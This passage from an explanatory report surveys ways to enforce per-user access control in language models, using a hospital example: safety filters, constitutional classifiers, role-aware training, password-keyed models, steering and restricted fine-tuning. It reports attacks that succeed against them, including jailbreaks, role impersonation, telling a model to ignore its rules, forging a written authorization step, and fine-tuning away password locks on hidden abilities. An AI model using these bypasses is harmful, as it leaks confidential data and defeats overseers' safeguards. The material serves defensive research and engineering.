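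*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a much larger drop. Qwen3Guard-8B was 85.3% accurate on the full test set but only 33.8% accurate on new prompts that did not come from public data. This seems inconsistent with its first place in the table above. The most likely explanation is that the new prompts were adversarial, while the harmful requests in *BELLS-O* were direct. Either way, the hospital would need to test a filter on its own staff's questions before trusting any published figure.

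### When forbidden requests are rare

Suppose the hospital's assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 touch restricted material, and the filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It stops 475 of the 500 and misses 25. It also stops 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995 permitted requests. So only about a third of the 1,470 requests it stops touch restricted material.

In general, if a share *p* of requests is forbidden, the recall is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of stopped requests that the filter was right to stop is

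*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, this fraction depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the hospital could cut that rate from 1% to 0.05%, the filter would wrongly stop about 50 people instead of 995, and 90% of its refusals would be correct. At Llama Guard's false-alarm rate of 6.4% for clinical questions, the filter would wrongly stop nearly 6,400.

The 995 will complain, and some will look for another way to get their work done. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that frustrated users may disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions, which removes the protection altogether. The 25 misses will draw fewer complaints because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of faulty permissions, nobody reports getting access they shouldn't have.

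The 5% of attempts that the filter misses may also not be random. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of passing, a user who tried fourteen would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter may stop every version of one question and let every version of another through. But a user who learns from each refusal can do better than chance, so the 95% figure is less accurate for determined users than for careless ones.

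### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for filters on live traffic. The filters are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language, which let Claude help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical agents. It then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains classifiers on them.

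*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, in which one classifier checked the question and another checked the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

The latest published version, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starts with a *linear probe*. While Claude processes a text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, its *activations*, which the software would otherwise discard. The probe turns them into a probability of harm,

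*P*(harm) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, developers learn the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has already computed *a*. If the score is high, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which examines the answer together with the question, and the two scores are then averaged with nearly equal weight. Since the first stage only passes suspicious exchanges on, it can afford plenty of false alarms. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Of 100,000 exchanges, then, about 5,500 would get a second look and 50 would end in a refusal.

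Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, setting the computing cost of the older one at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
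| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system is by far the cheapest, adding roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, though two of the others refused slightly fewer queries. Paid attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, defined as a strategy that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

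That figure counts successful strategies per attempt, and one strategy may work many times, so it isn't a miss rate like the 5% in the hospital example. A closer equivalent comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, on which roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe alone. The probe and a classifier together did better. These are the company's own measurements, and Waibl and colleagues left the system out of their comparison because outsiders can't install it on other models.

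### Filters that use the user's role

Anthropic's classifiers look for content that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The hospital needs a filter that treats the doctor and the clerk differently, and Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built one. It is a chain of five stages:

1. A language model judges whether someone in the user's role may ask this question.
2. The software adds the role to the search for documents.
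3. The model writes an answer.
4. A fact checker blocks statements that the documents don't support.
5. The language model judges whether the user's role permits the answer.

The first stage gives the model a short description of each role, asks which roles the question could come from, and checks whether the user's role is among them, all without looking up a permission. An administrator can therefore change a role by editing its description, without retraining the model.

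Real company files are confidential, so Lorenzo and colleagues tested the system on 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Each description was labelled with the types of character who can cast the spell. A wizard, for example, may ask about Fireball but not about the healing spell Cure Wounds. The system was supposed to refuse 261 of the 389 test queries and answer the other 128.

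With the best of four models, ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines recall with *precision* (the share of refusals that were correct), was 89%. The published precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.91 imply that it let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden queries and refused about 35 of the 128 permitted ones. At those rates, the hospital's 100,000 requests would produce about 45 leaks and more than 27,000 wrongful refusals. Error rates might be lower in ordinary traffic, because the test included deliberately awkward questions, but it did not include deliberate attacks.

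A plain comparison of the user's role with the label on each document did better than ARBITER, with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 93%. It let through only about 5 forbidden queries, while ARBITER leaked nearly five times as often. Lorenzo and colleagues call the results close because accuracy differs by six points, but the difference in leaks matters more for access control.

Even the label check leaked. When a paladin asked about Conjure Animals, a spell paladins can't cast, the software correctly withheld the document, but the model answered anyway from what it had learned in pretraining. The label check therefore needs an output filter to catch such answers. With the best model, checking only the questions caught 60% of forbidden queries, checking only the answers caught 87%, and checking both caught 91%. With DeepSeek-r1, checking the questions caught 85% and checking the answers caught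 44%, so an operator can't assume that one filter is always more useful.

### Was this reader entitled to the information?

The main objection to content filters as a form of access control is that a filter that judges only words must treat every reader the same. For example, a doctor may need to read "The surgeon postponed Anna Novak's operation because of an infection", but showing it to a clerk would be a breach of confidence. Even a filter that never misread a sentence would have to allow this one for both readers or block it for both.

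Jing and colleagues measured the problem with fifty scenarios, each placing one operation in four settings, two permitted and two forbidden. For example, a refund is permitted while the employee's authority is active and forbidden after a manager revokes it, but its text is harmless in both cases. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard did well at spotting harmful requests, but a smaller model from the same family approved all 80 permitted operations in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

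Filters can work fairly well when given information about who is asking and what they may do. Given the policy and the evidence of permission, two of the eight systems tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. On a harder set of 1,215 requests from published permission systems, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten.

When Jing and colleagues also required approval from gpt-oss-safeguard, this eliminated the one wrongful approval but also 171 rightful ones. A smaller Qwen model, when asked for a detailed written justification, failed to return a usable verdict in about three-quarters of cases. The software blocked those requests by default, so counting blocked operations would have made the filter look much better than it was.

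The correct answers for the 1,215 requests came from *policy engines*, ordinary programs that apply formally written permission rules. When the rules and facts are already in that form, such a program gets every case right, so there is little reason to ask a language model. *BACGUARD* similarly reports that a standard policy engine, given the same facts, made the same decisions as the new tool on incoming requests. A language model is more useful for working out the facts from messy text.

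To apply the clerk's permissions to an answer, the filter must establish which security domain the answer came from. The surrounding software can record the domain of a document it fetched or a tool it ran, but an answer from the model's weights has no such record. Even if the filter can identify the reader as a billing clerk, it has to guess the answer's domain from the wording.

The person asking may not be the only one who reads the answer. Bhatt and colleagues consider an employee, Alice, whose assistant drafts a reply to an email from Bob. They show that Bob can obtain documents he isn't allowed to see through the reply, even when a person reviews both his email and the draft. The check therefore has to cover the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer.

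### Updating a filter

Filters can be changed without retraining the model. An administrator who learns of a leak can add a pattern or rewrite a role description the same day. Retraining the assistant without the leaked records would take longer and might impair its other abilities.

Trained classifiers take longer to update. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that someone who got slightly past the filters would still not reach anything dangerous.

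In biology, that margin was at first so wide that Fable 5 passed almost every question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that several weeks of rewriting the rules and retraining cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests in dual-use fields such as virology still went to the weaker model, because a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack may ask the same thing. Anthropic's solution is to connect its filters to verified identity. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but the version open to everybody has strong filters and the other is limited to organisations that apply and qualify.

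Determined people do get past filters. Expert attackers found general ways round one of the intermediate designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks. How much this matters depends on what the model was trained on. If the hospital has trained its model on patient notes, anyone who gets round the filter can question a model that has learned from all of them, whereas a clerk whose model was never trained on the notes can't get anything from them this way.

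## Can a model be trained to answer according to who is asking?

Some researchers have tried to make the model itself respond to the user's permissions, instead of relying on a filter around it. One set of weights still holds all four of the hospital's security domains, but the model is meant to answer the doctor and refuse the clerk.

### Role instructions in the prompt

The simplest method needs no training, only a system prompt that states the user's role and what that role may see. *Permit* tested this on questions about medical records, with four kinds of staff and four permission levels for each. The model had the record in its input, and an answer counted as a leak if it disclosed anything above the user's level. Without rules in the prompt, two models leaked in about 97% of cases. With rules, Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 42.2%. The rules also made the Qwen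 model much worse at giving permitted information.

Users can also try to talk a model out of its instructions. When attackers told the Llama model to ignore its rules or claimed to be administrators, its leakage rose to 14.0%. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that users who pretended to hold another role succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt contained no access rules, and 28–31% of the time when it set out each department's rules.

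Jayaraman and colleagues went further and trained the model with the label, putting a short prefix such as "use domain 1" before every fine-tuning example and every later query. If the prefix had worked as a permission, the model would have answered questions about a domain well under that domain's prefix and badly under any other. The difference in performance was close to zero on every dataset, for both Llama and Mistral. The researchers think the model ignored the prefixes because they differed by only one or two *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and say other wordings might work better. The training also gave the model little reason to use the prefix, because every question came with the correct one and no example taught the model what to do when the prefix was wrong.

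### SudoLM: a password in the prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, supplied that kind of example. The name refers to `sudo`, a command that lets authorised users of a Unix computer act as its administrator. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the restricted knowledge, such as everything medical, and collects questions about it, together with questions that anybody may ask.
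2. Software draws ten random tokens. This meaningless string is the key, and an authorised user's requests carry it in the system prompt.
3. The training data pair each question with a preferred response and a rejected one. For a restricted question with the key, the model should prefer a full answer to a refusal. Without the key, it should prefer the refusal. For a public question, it should always prefer the answer.
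4. Further training makes the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less so.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation*, a common way to train models on people's preferences. Let *r*(*y*) be the probability that the model now gives to response *y*, divided by the probability it gave before this training began. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, the training minimises

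*L* = −log σ(β log *r*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − β log *r*(*y*<sub>l</sub>))

where σ again squeezes a number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may drift from where it started. At the start both ratios are 1 and *L* is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, *L* falls to about 0.49. For a restricted question, the full answer is *y*<sub>w</sub> when the key is present and *y*<sub>l</sub> when it is absent, so the model can do well on both kinds of example only by making its response depend on the key. Attackers use the same trick to plant *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

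Liu and colleagues tested the method on patients' questions from an online medical forum, mixed with general questions. Llama 3 8B answered every question it should have, and 99.67% of its answers were permitted. Those figures imply that it also answered about one in 200 of the forbidden questions. When given the key, it scored slightly higher on medical answers than a model with the same medical training and no lock.

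A second test protected particular facts. Liu and colleagues taught models about 200 invented authors and then locked the information about 20 of them. Of Llama 3's answers, 98.88% were permitted, but this figure hides most of the leaks because only one test request in eleven was forbidden. By calculation, the model answered about 43 of the 400 forbidden requests, or 11%. The rates were about 17% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 1% for the larger one. A whole subject such as medicine is probably easier to recognise than one person among many similar people, and the hospital's notes are about particular people.

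Nobody is likely to guess the key. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>45</sup> ten-token keys, and none of the 30 random keys that Liu and colleagues tried unlocked anything. They didn't report trying a key with nine of the ten tokens right. The more ordinary danger is that somebody passes the key on, since all authorised users share it. The developer can't replace it without further training, because the model has learned it.

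One key also allows only two levels of access, which is too few for a hospital with doctors, researchers and clerks. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with subtle signals that the software adds to each query according to who the user is. Other researchers trained models on whole lists of roles.

### From one key to a list of roles

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive directly supervises 19 people. The other has four departments with their own managers, who may see whatever the staff below them may see. The software puts the user's role before each question. Each question in the training data appears with two roles that may have the answer and two that may not, one of which doesn't exist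 in the organisation.

Small classifiers were more accurate than both language models that output only "true" or "false" and language models that either answer the question or refuse. They scored 90.0% on questions adapted from an existing collection and 89.3% on questions written for the purpose. But the classifiers only filter requests and don't answer them. The best models that did answer scored 79.7% and 85.3% on the two sets, and they answered 27% and 30% of the forbidden questions.

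Almost every model could spot a role that didn't exist. Real employees with the wrong role were much harder to catch, and the best answering models refused only 76% of their requests in one dataset and 70% in the other. This case matters most to the hospital, because its clerk is a real employee.

Some users also lied about their position, with openings such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". A model trained without such claims handled 70% of them correctly, and 87% after training on 100 examples. Almheiri and colleagues did not study how to add or change a role after training. With their method, reorganising the hospital could mean retraining the model.

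### Roles tested on database queries

In those experiments, a language model or a sorting procedure decided which role could ask which question, so some of the decisions treated as correct were debatable. Klisura and colleagues used a task with exact answers. A model receives a question in everyday language, a description of a database and a list of the tables and columns the user may read, and must either write a database query or refuse. An ordinary program determined the correct decision in each of about 55,000 cases.

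They tried three designs. In the simplest, the model decides and writes the query in one step. In another, one model writes the query and a verifier, also a language model, checks it against the permissions. The third fine-tunes a model on correct decisions. The results for Mistral 7B, without worked examples in the prompt, were:

| Design | Forbidden requests refused, Spider | Refusals that were correct, Spider | Forbidden requests refused, BIRD | Refusals that were correct, BIRD |
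|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, permissions in prompt | 56% | 64% | 61% | 50% |
| Query, then verifier | 84% | 91% | 87% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned | 93% | 94% | 81% | 56% |

Spider and BIRD are public collections of databases, and BIRD's are larger and have longer permission lists. The fine-tuned model did best on Spider, the source of its training data, with an F1 score of 0.933. On BIRD its score fell to 0.663. It let through about a fifth of the forbidden requests there, and nearly half of its refusals were wrong. The verifier, which had no special training, had a smaller drop in performance from Spider to BIRD.

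All three designs performed worse with longer permission lists. Between the shortest and longest lists in BIRD, the best F1 scores fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for the one-step design, from 0.90 to 0.69 with a verifier, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. A real hospital's rules would be long. Klisura and colleagues conclude that a model needs external checks in addition to its own handling of permissions. For database queries, the database can already provide this check by refusing the query.

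Models also made better decisions when they reasoned in writing first. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score in the one-step design fell from 0.832 to 0.743.

### Chain-of-Authorization: writing out the decision first

Li and colleagues made the written step compulsory. The software puts the user's permissions in the system prompt and labels every document and tool with the permission it requires. Before it answers, the model must write down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. If the clerk asked why the surgeon postponed Anna Novak's operation, the model would write that the question concerns patient notes, that this user may read only guidelines and invoices, and that the permissions don't match. It would then refuse.

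If *T* is this written decision, the probability of producing it and then the answer *Y* is

π<sub>θ</sub>(*Y*, *T* | *X*) = π<sub>θ</sub>(*T* | *X*) × π<sub>θ</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

The access decision is already in the model's context when it writes the answer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples in which the user had the right permission, the wrong one or none. Across five datasets, which covered knowledge in the weights, tools and documents in the input, the models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests.

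Compared with plain fine-tuning, this method barely changed accuracy for authorised users on mobile phone commands, but lowered it by 3 to 10 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in which Li and colleagues gave each of the 57 subjects its own permission. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 6.5% of questions about hazardous subjects from users without permission, even when nobody tried to trick it, while the two larger models answered none.

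Li and colleagues ran SudoLM's method on the same questions, with permission labels in place of a single key. The three retrained models refused most users who had no permission, but when a user had permission for another subject, they answered 79%, 98.5% and 100% of the forbidden questions. This is not quite a fair test, since SudoLM was designed for only two levels of access. The models also did poorly on questions they were allowed to answer. One scored 14% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so the training may have gone badly. Still, the result fits Almheiri and colleagues' finding that a valid but wrong permission is the hard case.

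Li and colleagues tested whether the written decision controls the answer by altering it. When they inserted a false statement that the permissions didn't match, refusals of legitimate requests rose from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the written decision. That dependence may also be a weakness, because someone who could insert a false "match" might gain unauthorized access.

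### Steering the model instead of retraining it

The training methods described so far change the model's weights for every user. *Steering* instead adjusts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that Anthropic's probe reads, while the model works on a request. The adjustment can differ for each user and leaves the weights unchanged, so one stored copy can serve the doctor and the clerk at the same time.

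*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a version that needs no training. The developer runs sample questions for each permission through the model and averages the activations at a few chosen layers. Each average is that permission's *anchor*. When a real request arrives, the software measures how far its activations are from the anchor for the user's permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations *h* to

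*h*′ = *h* + α(*c*<sub>p</sub> − *h*) − β Σ<sub>j</sub>(*c*<sub>j</sub> − *h*)

Here *c*<sub>p</sub> is the anchor for the user's own permission, the *c*<sub>j</sub> are the anchors for permissions the user lacks, α sets the strength of the pull and β the strength of the push. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, (4, 2), with the clerk's anchor at (0, 0) and a single forbidden anchor, the doctor's, at (5, 3). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the pull adds (−2, −1), the push adds (−0.2, −0.2), and the model continues with (1.8, 0.8).

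The test used 11,000 questions about a company with five departments. Steering cut violations to 0.5–0.9%, compared with 1.8–3.3% for rules in the prompt. The rate was only 2.5–4.7% with no access rules, so these questions were not very demanding. The measure counts restricted terms in the answer, so it might miss a paraphrase. The impersonation results are more informative. With steering, users who pretended to hold another role succeeded 8–10% of the time, down from 28–31% with rules in the prompt. Steering made responses take 10–25% longer.

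*Permit* combines steering with a little training. It starts from the observation that changing the permission in the prompt shifts the activations in only a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, 13 directions account for 80% of the variation. The method learns a matrix *R* that picks out a small set of such directions, and for each permission *k* a small matrix *W<sub>k</sub>* and a list of numbers *b<sub>k</sub>*. It then replaces *h* with

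*h*′ = *h* + α*R*<sup>T</sup>(*W<sub>k</sub>Rh* + *b<sub>k</sub>* − *Rh*)

The main model stays fixed, and the learned parts are about 0.002% of its size. On the medical records, leakage with rules in the prompt was 9.0% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen. The learned parts reduced it to 0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. Neither model lost much useful information, and Qwen gave far more of it than with rules alone. Under attack, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases instead of 14.0%. A weak adjustment lets restricted details through, while a very strong one removes permitted details as well.

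Both papers on steering show that activations form separate clusters for different permissions, and they treat this as a sign that the model represents access boundaries. But the prompt in the *Permit* experiment stated the permission in words, so the clusters may reflect only differences in wording. Li and colleagues' results support this reading. In a model without special training, requests with no permission formed their own cluster, but requests with the right permission overlapped heavily with requests with the wrong one. The activations seemed to reflect whether a permission was present, but not whether it covered the question. The right and wrong permissions separated only after Li and colleagues' training, and only once the model had written out its decision.

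### What the lock leaves in place

In all these methods except those that work on input text, the forbidden knowledge stays in the weights used to answer the clerk. The model withholds it because of learned behavior or an adjustment that the software makes as it runs. None of the methods therefore meets the standard of non-interference.

Even a correct refusal can reveal information to the clerk. Suppose the model refuses to discuss Anna Novak's treatment, but replies that it has no information about a patient when the clerk makes up a name. She now knows that Novak is a patient. PostgreSQL avoids this by returning no rows in either case. A developer could train the model to give the same reply to both questions, but would have to trust that it had learned to do so for every name.

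Such locks are also easy to remove for someone who can train the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They found that a little more fine-tuning, often on a single good example, restored most of that ability without the password.

The clerk can't do this from a chat window. A department with permission to fine-tune the shared model for its own work could, perhaps without meaning to. Anyone who copies the weights could too. With a steered model, they wouldn't need to do any training, because the weights were never locked and the model can be run without the steering software. *Permit* therefore offers no formal guarantee and presents its method as an addition to existing access controls.

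### The case for one model

Liu and colleagues considered three alternatives before they built SudoLM. A developer could make a separate version of the model for each group of users, but would then have to train, test and update every version. Separate adapters for each security domain avoid some of that work but have other problems. A filter could instead select acceptable responses from an unrestricted model. But that model ignores the user's permissions, so it may include restricted information in every response, even when public knowledge would be enough. The filter would then reject every response, and the user would get a refusal.

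A single model can also make the policy easy to change, although this depends on the method. With Chain-of-Authorization, an administrator who moves a clerk to the research department only has to change the labels in the system prompt, though a new kind of permission might need new training examples. Anchoring needs a small sample of questions for each new permission, and *Permit* needs a short round of training that leaves the main model unchanged. SudoLM and the role-aware models are much less flexible because the model learns their keys and roles during training.

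The best argument for this training may be that a model can give part of an answer. If the clerk asks why the Novak invoice includes two extra nights, a refusal would be unhelpful and the full explanation would breach confidence. A model that responds to her role could tell her that the stay was extended for clinical reasons and that the charge is correct. *Permit* was built for this kind of graded disclosure, and its results show that a model can leave out restricted details and keep most of the rest. In its tests, however, the restricted details were in a record that the software had put in the input. If the fields of a record are labelled, the software could delete the forbidden ones before the model reads them, and the model would have nothing to withhold. Training and steering are more useful when the sensitive part is mixed into ordinary prose and nobody can mark it in advance. They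 are also safer when the user is allowed to see most of the material anyway, such as a nurse who needs a shorter version of what the doctor sees, because an occasional failure then reveals little.

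## Does it help to split the work among separate, narrower models?

The surest way to keep the patient notes out of the clerk's answers is to give her a model that was never trained on them. The hospital would fine-tune several models on different sets of documents and control access to each model as a whole, as it does for a file. Software would then only have to check who has signed in, without judging what a question means or where an answer came from.

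### The rule for sharing a fine-tuned model

When an organisation fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents, Bhatt and colleagues would let a person use the result only if that person is allowed to read every document in the set. The doctor and the researcher could share a model fine-tuned on the guideline and the trial data, but the clerk could not use it.

The rule works because nothing else goes into the model. Write it as

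*M* = *F*(θ<sub>0</sub>, *S*, *r*)

where *F* is the training procedure, θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the public model's weights, *S* is the set of training documents and *r* is the random numbers that the training software draws. The researcher may read everything in *S*, and anyone can download θ<sub>0</sub>, so with enough computing power she could train an equivalent model herself. The hospital's copy can't tell her anything about the patient notes that she couldn't have found out without it.

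This arrangement satisfies non-interference, because changing the patient notes and retraining with the same random numbers would give exactly the same weights. The guarantee holds whatever the researcher types, and even if she copies the weights and trains them further, because the notes were never in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, by contrast, have their hidden abilities in the weights.

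The argument depends on *S* including everything that shaped the model. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers (*distillation*). If the larger model learned from the patient notes, they can influence the smaller one through those answers, even though its own training folder contains no notes. The same problem arises if the "public" base model was already trained on some internal files.

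The access control lists must also be correct. Microsoft's research project *FineACL* includes attacks that exploit badly administered lists. A wrong list on an ordinary file exposes that file until somebody corrects the list. If the hospital has already trained a model on the file, correcting the list doesn't remove the file's contents from the model's weights.

The rule is also strict, because one forbidden document among ten thousand bars a person from using the model at all, even if that document made no detectable difference to it. Like non-interference in general, the rule does not solve the inference problem.

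### Readers and documents as a graph

Bhatt and colleagues draw the access control lists as a graph to find out which models the rule allows. Readers go on one side and documents on the other, and a line connects each reader to each document they may read. Mathematicians call this a *bipartite graph* because every line runs from one side to the other. The hospital's graph has seven lines: three for the doctor, two for the researcher and two for the clerk.

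A safe model corresponds to a *biclique*, which is a group of readers and a group of documents with every possible link between them. The hospital has four bicliques that it can't enlarge without breaking the rule:

| Readers who share the model | What the model may learn | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and researcher | guideline, trial data | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Doctor, researcher and clerk | guideline | 3 × 1 = 3 |
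| Doctor | guideline, trial data, patient notes | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Clerk | guideline, invoices | 1 × 2 = 2 |

If the hospital added the patient notes to the first model, the researcher would lose access to the model because she has no link to those notes. If the hospital added the clerk as a user, it would have to remove the trial data.

A model for more readers can therefore usually be trained on fewer documents. The model for all three people can use only one of the four bodies of data. The model for the doctor and the researcher can use two, and the doctor's own model can use three. An organisation could train a separate model for each person, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this far too expensive. It could instead train one model for everybody, but that model can be trained only on what the whole organisation can already read, which may leave out most of what would have made it useful.

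### Choosing which model to build

If an administrator knows who should use the model, the software just goes through the documents and keeps those that everyone in the group may read. Finding the best group is harder when the administrator has no preference. One reasonable target is the biclique with the most links, since it balances the number of readers against the number of documents.

Finding that biclique is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast on every graph, and most computer scientists think none exists. Three readers can form only seven groups, so a person can check the hospital example by hand. Twenty readers can form over a million, and 150 can form about 10<sup>45</sup>. Faster methods avoid trying every group, but they can still be slow when many people are allowed to read many of the same documents, as is common in companies.

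Bhatt and colleagues take a shortcut:

1. Treat each distinct access control list in the collection as a possible group of readers.
2. Find all the documents that everyone in this group may read.
3. Add anybody else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the result if it has too few readers or too few documents.
5. Of the results that remain, choose the one with the most links.

This is fast when a few lists govern many documents. A million documents with 500 distinct lists need about 500 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer.

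The shortcut can miss the best answer. Suppose Priya, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Priya, Ben and Dev may read another. The software tries these two groups and finds three links for each. Priya and Ben could share a model trained on both documents, with four links, but the software never tries that pair because no document has a list of just those two people. Bhatt and colleagues show that the method finds the largest biclique whenever that biclique's readers match one of the existing lists.

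Even the largest biclique may not be the most useful one. Suppose the hospital has 100 doctors, 20 researchers and 30 clerks, with 200 guideline documents, 1,000 trial records, 50,000 patient notes and 30,000 invoices. A model for the doctors alone would have 100 × 51,200 links, or about 5.1 million, while one for doctors and researchers would have 120 × 1,200, or 144,000. The software would choose the doctors' model because there are so many notes, and the other 50 people would have no model. If the administrator required at least 110 readers, the software would choose the model for doctors and researchers.

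Counting links also gives a routine invoice the same weight as the hospital's main treatment guideline. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important people and documents more weight, but leave that to future work.

### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft has put the rule into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies train models on their own data and workflows (Microsoft, 2025). The person building a model picks files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and then picks the groups of staff who should have the model. According to Microsoft's instructions, the software doesn't train the model on any file that those groups can't open. It also suggests other groups so that the model can safely learn from more material, according to Microsoft's FAQ.

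Permissions are harder to keep up to date after training. According to Microsoft's admin guide, the software copies the chosen files and records their access control lists when it tunes the model. If the originals change, the copy stays the same until somebody retrains the model. The model's owner can change who has access to it at any time. So if the hospital removes a researcher from the trial, somebody may also have to remember to remove her access to the model. Bhatt and colleagues list changing permissions among the problems that still need work.

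Deletion is simpler because when an administrator deletes a tuned agent, the software also deletes its model and the copied files. Until then, retention and data-loss-prevention policies on the original files don't apply to the copies, so the hospital would have to protect the copies separately.

Microsoft is now replacing this product. According to a notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the last day for new tuning through the existing templates was 20 August 2026, and Microsoft planned to make a successor generally available from December. Models that companies had already tuned would keep working. In June, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a related product, which keeps the rule that only people who could see the underlying data may use a model built from it. Microsoft opened that product's private preview to more customers on 18 November.

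One of the first customers, the accounting firm EY, plans to give its tuned agent to 75,000 tax professionals. Under the rule, that model can learn only from material that all 75,000 are allowed to read. The rule probably works much better for general tax expertise than for individual clients' files.

Everyone who will read the output needs permission, so a doctor who asks for help writing an email to the clerk should get a model that both of them may use. In the hospital example, that is the one trained only on the guideline. If the email is going to someone outside the hospital, there may be no such model. In that case, Bhatt and colleagues would have the system use a public one.

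### The case for small specialised models

Cost is another reason for companies to split the work. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that most agents use only a narrow part of what a large model can do. An agent that processes invoices mainly has to recognise a few kinds of request, pull out some numbers and call a tool in a fixed format. They think a small model can learn that. They call a model "small" if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to be practical for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with under 10 billion parameters.

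They estimated that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on a graphics processor. As *Exstill* notes, they also estimated that small models could take over 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. Large models would still handle conversation and difficult reasoning. *Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* (2026) recommends a similar design for businesses, with specialised models in narrow roles, a small router to coordinate them and external tools to fetch data.

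Belcak and colleagues argue that comparisons of model size usually ignore fine-tuning, and that agents tend to break complex jobs into steps simple enough for a small model. They are answering the objection that larger models understand language better and so should do better even on narrow tasks.

Later evidence supports them for repetitive work. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, tested three small models on seven business tasks without retraining them. Another agent rewrote the software around each model, for example by adding a fixed plan or removing tools the model didn't need. In one of the best results, Gemma 4 26B improved from 75.0% to 98.3% on a task about departmental budgets, slightly above the 97.3% of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8% of the cost. The changes significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task, but only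 seven matched the large model. They helped most on tasks where every case followed much the same steps.

Results are weaker on more varied work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested two models of around 30 billion parameters on 729 business tasks, without tuning them for the work. With the best of three ways of operating the software, they completed 46.1% and 54.5% of the tasks, fewer than the leading commercial models did.

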